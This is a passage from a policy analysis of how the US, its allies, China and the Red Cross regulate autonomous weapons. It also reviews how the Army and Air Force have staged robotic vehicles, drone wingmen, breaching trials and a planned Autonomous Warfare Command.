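The Senate draft looks stricter than the directive in one respect. The munition with no radio could pass the present senior review if its crew chose the area and time carefully. The draft's requirement for supervision and a way to intervene, read literally, would rule it out unless a timer that makes it crash harmlessly counts as a way to stop it. The failure database would help staged programmes most, because reviewers could see how a weapon had performed before widening its use.

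The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to an earlier part of the process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" and said the Pentagon had used such software heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

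There is a good argument for the House approach. A Patriot operator in 2003 who accepted the computer's label formally exercised human judgement but relied mostly on the computer's assessment. A rule based only on who gives final approval does not account for this. However, much staff software influences operations in some way, and three senior officials cannot review all of it.

The House and Senate each released a version of the final defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on December 8, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that they had not settled all their differences. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) nonetheless calls the House committee's text the final version. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on standards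 for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and the availability of the Pentagon test office's annual reports.

No section heading in the bill's procurement and research titles mentions the directive or human judgement over force. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the two committees' proposals, because Congress has not always put rules on the directive in those titles. It put one earlier rule in the research title of a defence act, but it put the rules on annual reports and waivers in the general provisions, which come much later.

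### Disputes over definitions and speed

Analysts also disagree about how the directive should define an autonomous weapon. Mande and Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on drone hit rates, would extend the definition to software that coordinates weapons. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the definitions need updating but not an overhaul.

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a convoy, and a program on a headquarters server divides the vehicles among ten munitions. The attack is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the group. If the program then detects more vehicles a kilometre away and sends three munitions after them, no person has selected those vehicles. The munitions have not selected them either, since each one went where the server sent it.

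A reader could reasonably treat the server and the munitions as one weapon system that selects targets, which would need a senior review under the directive. A contractor could argue just as sincerely that the server is planning software and the munitions are semi-autonomous. Adding one sentence to the directive could settle this case, if it said that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets, wherever that software runs. This favours clarifying the directive over fully rewriting it. The added sentence would not cover software that only recommends targets, which is the House committee's concern.

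The other dispute is over how quickly to adopt autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the military should deliberate before it runs "head on" into them, "because bad things could happen". The administration sees delay as the bigger danger. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption. The officials setting it up wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not grant new ones (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

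The need for counter-drone weapons, however urgent, is a poor reason to weaken the senior review, because a supervised weapon that shoots down drones to protect a base or vehicle will often be exempt already. The Pentagon has not published how many weapons went through the review or how long they took, so outsiders cannot tell how much time it adds for other weapons.

Some observers think the 2023 version already made approval easier. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they now knew which criteria they had to meet. Critics of autonomous weapons object to this, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air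 & Space Forces Magazine that AI for planning and targeting needs congressional oversight, but that lawmakers would struggle to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

### Britain, NATO, China and the Red Cross

British policy is close to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts. Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. It has therefore avoided some of the American arguments about wording, but it also has no clear threshold for extra scrutiny.

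In 2021, NATO's members agreed on general principles for military AI that cover lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, the ability to switch a system off and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, a system should have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. Each country still decides whether a machine may select a target.

China has told the UN that it wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it gave them five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Very few weapons would have all five. China regards other autonomous weapons as acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. A munition with no radio would escape the ban if its software did not learn in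 flight, but it would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. China's position on weapons that fit neither category is unclear.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed the tightest limits. It wants states to ban all autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict what they can target, how long, over what area and on what scale they can be used, and in what situations, for example only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

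| Rules or proposal | Could a force widen a weapon's freedom in stages? |
|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, with new senior reviews for substantial changes |
| Senate committee's draft | Yes, but perhaps not as far as weapons that nobody can supervise |
| British policy | Yes, if human involvement suits each new setting |
| NATO principles | Yes, from one tested use to the next, with each country setting the steps |
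| China's stated position | Yes, as long as people can stop the weapon |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes against equipment within set limits, but never against people |

The Red Cross proposal would not let a machine target people whatever its test results, even if a sentry gun had correctly identified enemy soldiers in 100,000 trials. Supporters of the American approach would reply that a more accurate weapon could spare civilians. But the Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's calculation decide whether a person dies, and better accuracy does not address that objection.

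Governments have discussed these limits since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A formal group of experts took over the talks in 2017 and was due to present its work to a review conference in November 2026. Drafts in the talks have proposed banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting others, for example by limiting their targets and where and for how long they operate. Such a treaty would allow staged permission.

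The convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In 2023, the United States issued a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

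## How armed services have planned and carried out the stages

Rules on the use of force limit what a machine may do, but within those limits each service decides which jobs machines take over first, and by when. In March 2017, the US Army published a 30-page plan for this, covering air and ground robots up to 2040. Enough time has passed to compare the plan with what happened.

### The Army's plan to 2040

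U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a September 2016 draft on robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), sets out the plan in detail. The final version kept the draft's three periods but started the first a year later, in 2017, according to C4ISRNet (2017). IDGA, a conference organiser, lists the same priorities as the draft in its summary of the final version, *The Army’s Priorities for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*.

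The Army expected robots to progress from cable control to radio control, then to performing some functions on their own, and finally to full autonomy. In 2016 it rated most of its robots between radio control and partial autonomy.

| Period | Supply | Combat vehicles | Reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Uncrewed trucks follow a crewed one | Research on driving off-road | More small robots and drones for soldiers on foot |
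| 2021–2030 | The lead truck loses its crew too | First uncrewed vehicles, driven remotely or partly autonomous | Swarms that cover larger areas |
| 2031–2040 | Trucks are fully automated, and uncrewed aircraft deliver cargo | Vehicles manoeuvre by themselves | Swarms go in ahead of the troops |

This order sensibly puts roads before rough ground and supply before combat. Its weak point is the assumption that convoy technology would transfer to combat vehicles. Following another truck along a road does little to develop the ability to detect a ditch hidden in grass, and the draft describes off-road driving as the greatest technological challenge for uncrewed combat vehicles.

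The periods also depended more on dates and money than on test results. The Army had part of the funding for the near-term goals, had requested funding for the middle period, and had only limited research money for the years after 2030. It wrote that it would give soldiers prototypes to test without waiting for perfect off-road software. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the plan needed another point at which poor results would keep a vehicle from moving to the next stage.

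Some goals were too vague to check. The draft says that automated convoys will "achieve full autonomy" between 2021 and 2030, but also that full autonomy will not arrive in that period. The Army may have meant that convoys would reach it before other systems. Robert Sadowski, a senior Army roboticist, expected soldiers to stay with the trucks to guard them even then, according to Kimmons (2017), in *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*.

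### What had happened by 2026

In one scenario in the draft, set in April 2025, an enemy invades an ally's capital. Convoys of uncrewed trucks following crewed lead vehicles carry fuel and ammunition 700 miles, so the Army can use its early transport space for combat troops.

U.S. Army budget papers for fiscal 2019 describe a convoy programme in which a crewed truck would lead as many as seven uncrewed ones. The first efforts would control no more than three, and those would still have room for drivers.

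Following was a good place to start because it could give the Army most of the reduction in crew with far less autonomy than a crewless lead truck needs. Suppose a convoy has 40 trucks with two soldiers in each, or 80 in all. If each crewed truck leads three empty ones, the convoy needs 20 soldiers. With seven followers it needs ten, so removing the crews from the lead trucks as well would save only those last ten. The savings from following depend on the followers being reliable enough to travel without safety drivers.

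In August 2026 the Army was still experimenting with autonomous trucks at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, so convoys like the one in the scenario were probably not routine. The deadline for the first uncrewed combat vehicles is 2030, the end of the middle period, but the Army has already stopped the programme that was supposed to produce them.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The U.S. Army wanted the Robotic Combat Vehicle to scout ahead of crewed armour and guard its flanks. Under a draft plan in a March 2017 Army briefing, soldiers would drive a "robotic wingman" by remote control until 2023, using converted troop carriers or Humvees. From 2023 to 2035, a more capable version would follow a leader or drive between waypoints.

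By 2019 the Army planned three sizes of robotic combat vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The light version would weigh up to 10 tons, and the Army would accept losing it in battle. The medium version, at 10 to 20 tons, was meant to survive better. The heavy version, at up to 30 tons, would need to survive as well as a crewed vehicle and carry a gun able to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle. Operators would ride in crewed vehicles. The Army hoped that one person could eventually control several robots, but that depended on better navigation software.

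In January 2020 the US Army chose QinetiQ to build four light prototypes of its Robotic Combat Vehicle and Textron to build four medium ones. Janes' *US Army ‘defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development* reports that a medium prototype fired its gun in a trial at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in June 2021. A firing trial can show that the gun and its mount work, but it shows little about whether the vehicle can cross a field by itself.

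The Army then cut the programme back. In August 2023 its acquisition chief put off the medium version and called the light one "a necessary first step". By March 2024 the Army planned a single vehicle on a common chassis, and four teams were competing to build it. It expected to choose one team around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip the first unit in fiscal 2028.

The software was well behind this schedule. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The Army's own software package, the Robotic Technology Kernel, was also having trouble, and officials conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited kinds of missions. They argued that the way to improve the robots was to put them in the field and observe the results.

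Starting with limited missions fits a staged approach. But companies complained that the Army planned to obtain the vehicle, payloads and communications equipment separately, and they could not tell who would make the parts work together. The Army replied that this spread its risk, because a single supplier's complete robot might be the wrong one. Both points are fair, since buying parts separately makes it easier to replace a bad one, but someone still has to be responsible for the whole machine.

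In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* reported that Textron had won the competition. Around the same time, Army leaders proposed cancelling the programme in an exercise to find budget cuts of 8 percent, according to a TipRanks summary of the outlet's later reporting. The Army halted the programme in early May, hours after announcing a large reorganisation. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that a two-star general told staff that work on the vehicle would stop.

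The Army said it decided to cancel the Robotic Combat Vehicle because it did not want to depend on one supplier or pay almost $3 million for each vehicle. It said it still needed robotic combat vehicles and wanted a group of companies to contribute the best robotics and software. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

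Cost was probably the immediate cause, since the Army had known about the poor off-road software for almost a year and had continued with the competition anyway. But the software also reduced what the Army would get for its money, because a vehicle that needs its own operator riding close behind saves fewer people and keeps the operator nearer the enemy. Three million dollars is also a lot to pay for a vehicle that the Army expects to lose. A unit that lost ten in a week would need $30 million to replace them.

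### Mixed formations and the trials at Fort Bragg

Before the halt, the Army had begun to think about whole units of robots and humans instead of single vehicles. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) describes a team that General James Rainey was assembling for this work. Rainey's Army Futures Command would write the requirements, a second office would coordinate the equipment, and the Combined Arms Center would work out how mixed units would affect doctrine, supply and training.

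Rainey wanted robots to go first into ambushes, minefields and river crossings, and said the Army "should never again trade blood for first contact". People would still make the ethical decisions in combat. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman was less sure who should support whom. A robot might put a soldier in a better position to do what only a person can do, or a soldier might put the robot in position, as a handler does with a working dog. The answer affects training, because a handler mostly needs to know what the dog can and cannot do.

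The 2017 strategy put easier driving first, while Rainey started with the jobs most likely to kill soldiers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* had listed several of these in 2018, including bomb disposal, clearing routes and breaching obstacles. Breaching means opening a lane through mines, wire and ditches, often under enemy fire. These jobs can be very hard for a machine, but the alternative is sending people, so a commander may reasonably accept a robot that fails often.

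Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in August 2026, tested machines for breaching. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that it brought together autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and defences against drones. The machines did parts of the sensing, moving and clearing. Soldiers planned the flight routes and operated small Bumblebee drones, and a turret for stopping enemy drones needed a person's authorisation to engage.

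Using all the equipment on one problem was a good choice, because the machines have to work together in a real breach. Soldiers and companies collected feedback to guide later designs, which is useful at this stage, but to measure reliability, testers would need to count things like missed mines. If a detector finds 95 percent of mines and a lane contains ten, it would miss at least one about 40 percent of the time. Losing a robot to that mine may be acceptable, but the vehicles behind it could be stuck in the lane under fire.

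In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire while their operators are out of sight, and it plans to assess the breaching unit in early 2027. On October 1 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army wants to buy and field breaching robots, combat vehicles and several other autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028.

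That leaves at most about a year and a half after the assessment. At one breach a day, the 230 failure-free runs needed to show 99 percent reliability would take almost eight months. The schedule allows for one such series, but leaves little time to fix a serious fault and start again.

Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers whose analysis Oliverio describes, argue that a few robots will not change how a brigade fights. They say a brigade needs enough robots, doing enough jobs, to change how the whole unit moves. They would send some ahead to find enemy positions and usable routes, and use others to carry supplies across exposed ground. This is a good argument against judging autonomy by single demonstrations. But a fault that the machines share does more harm when there are more of them, so buying at scale calls for more evidence beforehand.

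### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force has got further with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. It plans to buy them in increments, each with newer technology and abilities, so companies can deliver a limited aircraft early and the Air Force can ask for more abilities in the next version.

The pilot of a crewed fighter gives a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) drone a task, and the drone's software works out how to do it. The drones are supposed to extend the fighters' reach, carry extra weapons and gather intelligence. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects that by 2032 they will perform "many of the same missions" as crewed fighters do now, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

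Flight tests have covered much simpler work than combat missions. The February 2026 flights with outside firms' software mainly showed that the software connections worked. In combat, the aircraft would also have to respond to an enemy, stay useful when its link fails, and avoid taking too much of the pilot's attention.

Production has moved quickly all the same:

- In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, as D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, and Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reported.
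- By the end of July, the first of Anduril's aircraft built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*.
- In September Meink announced the target of at least 500 aircraft in service by 2032, and new names for the two designs, the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.
- In October General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it meet the rising demand (Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

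The money requested so far would cover only a small part of the target of 500 aircraft. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million for fiscal 2027 to start buying the first increment. It had earlier aimed for a price of about $30 million each, a third of the cost of an F-35 fighter, and officials say the programme is coming in below that. At $30 million each, the request would pay for at most 33 aircraft. The service would then have to buy more than 90 a year for the next five years to reach 500.

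The Air Force is also buying aircraft before it has chosen a main supplier of mission software. The common software interface reduces the risk, because the first aircraft can do simple jobs and take on harder ones after updates, as long as testers check each update. But if the software improves more slowly than the factories produce aircraft, the service will own a large fleet that needs a lot of help from busy pilots.

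An Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada is meant to catch some of these problems. While the manufacturers are still developing the aircraft, the squadron uses them in exercises and works out how they will fit into the fleet.

The aircraft programme has avoided some of the trouble that hurt the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Both programmes bought software separately from the vehicle, but the Air Force had tested a standard connection between software and aircraft in flight before it ordered production. It also had an easier environment to work in.

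### What doctrine says about the human role

Proposals for doctrine, a force's official guidance on how to fight, can consider the role of people more carefully than purchasing plans do. In a 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, the British Ministry of Defence argued that military advantage would depend heavily on how well a force combined people with machines, and also on the machines themselves.

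RUSI's *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from a London defence think tank, bases its strategy on a similar idea. Britain and the United States may not keep a lasting lead in AI, and their opponents have more equipment close to likely battlefields. But both countries trust their junior soldiers to adapt and innovate, which the guide considers hard for authoritarian rivals to copy. It recommends starting with a limited set of uses, including sensing, planning, deception, cheaper forces and uncrewed supply. The argument is plausible, although Ukraine's experience suggests that trust in junior soldiers helps most when they can also get new equipment and software quickly.

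Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University proposed a more detailed model in April 2026. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe five levels of autonomy and what people should do at each:

| Level | What the AI does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the output |
| 2, advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Question its assumptions |
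| 3, supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Review its work at fixed points and step in |
| 4, conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | Build in ethical limits and make clear who is accountable |
| 5, high | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Test it before use and limit it through doctrine |

Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. People would be more involved in high-risk decisions, while the system could have more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones. The system would pause for a person at set points as a situation escalated, show how it reached its output, and keep records that others could check. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people stop engaging with the machine's work, and that extra autonomy doesn't by itself cause this.

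The model has an advantage over a plan made of dates because it lets the level of autonomy go down as well as up. It has most difficulty with decisions that are both risky and urgent. A Patriot crew facing a possible missile had equally strong reasons to involve people more and to let the machine act, and the model gives no general way to choose between them. A mandatory pause for approval also depends on a working communications link. Like other single scales, the model can hide differences between functions of the same machine. The Royal Australian Air Force treats these functions separately in its description of the Ghost Bat.

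Chinese official writing describes stages for whole armed forces, from mechanised forces to "informationised" ones, which depend on networks and data, and then to "intelligentised" ones, which make heavy use of AI. China's 2019 defence white paper placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon". The country's leaders have set modernisation goals for 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century. These stages show where China wants to invest, but commanders cannot use them to judge whether a particular robot is ready to drive alone.

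According to the 2018 Congressional Research Service report, Russia aimed for remotely controlled and autonomous robots to make up 30 percent of its combat power by 2030. Because the goal counts both kinds, Russia could meet it without making any robot more autonomous. The Uran-9, one of Russia's early ground robots, carried a cannon and missiles and had an operator within three kilometres.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

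In a speech on September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to put one headquarters in charge of spreading autonomous systems across the US services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The headquarters would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

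According to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent, the officials setting up the command were to issue guidance to the services on careers in robotics by December 4 and discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of the month. They plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command operating at a basic level by October 1. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command.

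Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". US Special Operations Command already has such powers, which let it buy its own specialised equipment, develop doctrine and train its forces. The memo's instruction on careers would give the new command an early say in training. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, says the command would focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities that the services can use in operations. Each service would set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

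The Pentagon argues that its purchasing system cannot keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*) and that its drone projects are too scattered. There is some support for this, since the services have built separate networks and software standards, and the companies competing to build the Robotic Combat Vehicle could not tell who would put its parts together. A central command could settle such questions, and a career path in robotics could keep operators in the job long enough to become experts.

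There are also good reasons to doubt the plan. The mission in the memo is to build cost-effective uncrewed systems quickly and at scale, and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more than the United States in each encounter. The mission does not include showing that the systems are reliable. A headquarters that succeeds by fielding machines quickly has little reason to slow down after a bad test result, and the Pentagon's independent test office now has far fewer staff to object.

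Separating robots from the units that use them could also make teamwork harder. A breaching robot has to work with engineers and tanks, so its operators need to train with them. The service components might prevent this separation or just add another layer of staff. The Army ordered its own autonomy command the day after Hegseth's speech, and *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) describes the command's aim in similar terms. Someone will have to decide which headquarters writes the requirements for an Army robot.

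Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where longbows helped an English army defeat a larger French one. Vincent points out that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War. Longbowmen also needed years of practice, so the battle supports the case for training at least as much as the case for buying weapons quickly.

### What has set the pace

Budgets and schedules have influenced the American programmes more visibly than reliability has. The Army divided the stages in its strategy by date and funding. It continued the Robotic Combat Vehicle after a poor software assessment and stopped it when its price became a problem. The Air Force ordered aircraft four months after announcing the first flights with outside mission software, and before choosing a main supplier.

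Reliability has mattered more in deciding what the machines are allowed to do. Weak off-road software limited the missions the Army expected of its early combat vehicles, and the Air Force's prototypes performed only basic tasks on their first flights. Officials may also have given reliability more weight in private than in public, since a price is easier to explain than a software fault.

In Ukraine, enemy jamming created an immediate need for particular autonomous functions, such as guiding a drone through its last few hundred metres. American planners are preparing for a possible war with a capable enemy, so they have a reason to hurry but get less feedback on which functions work.

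If the robots do badly in the breaching assessment in early 2027, the Army's response will show whether it puts reliability ahead of its schedule. It could delay fielding them or give them a narrower job, or it could still field them by fiscal 2028 for the same job.
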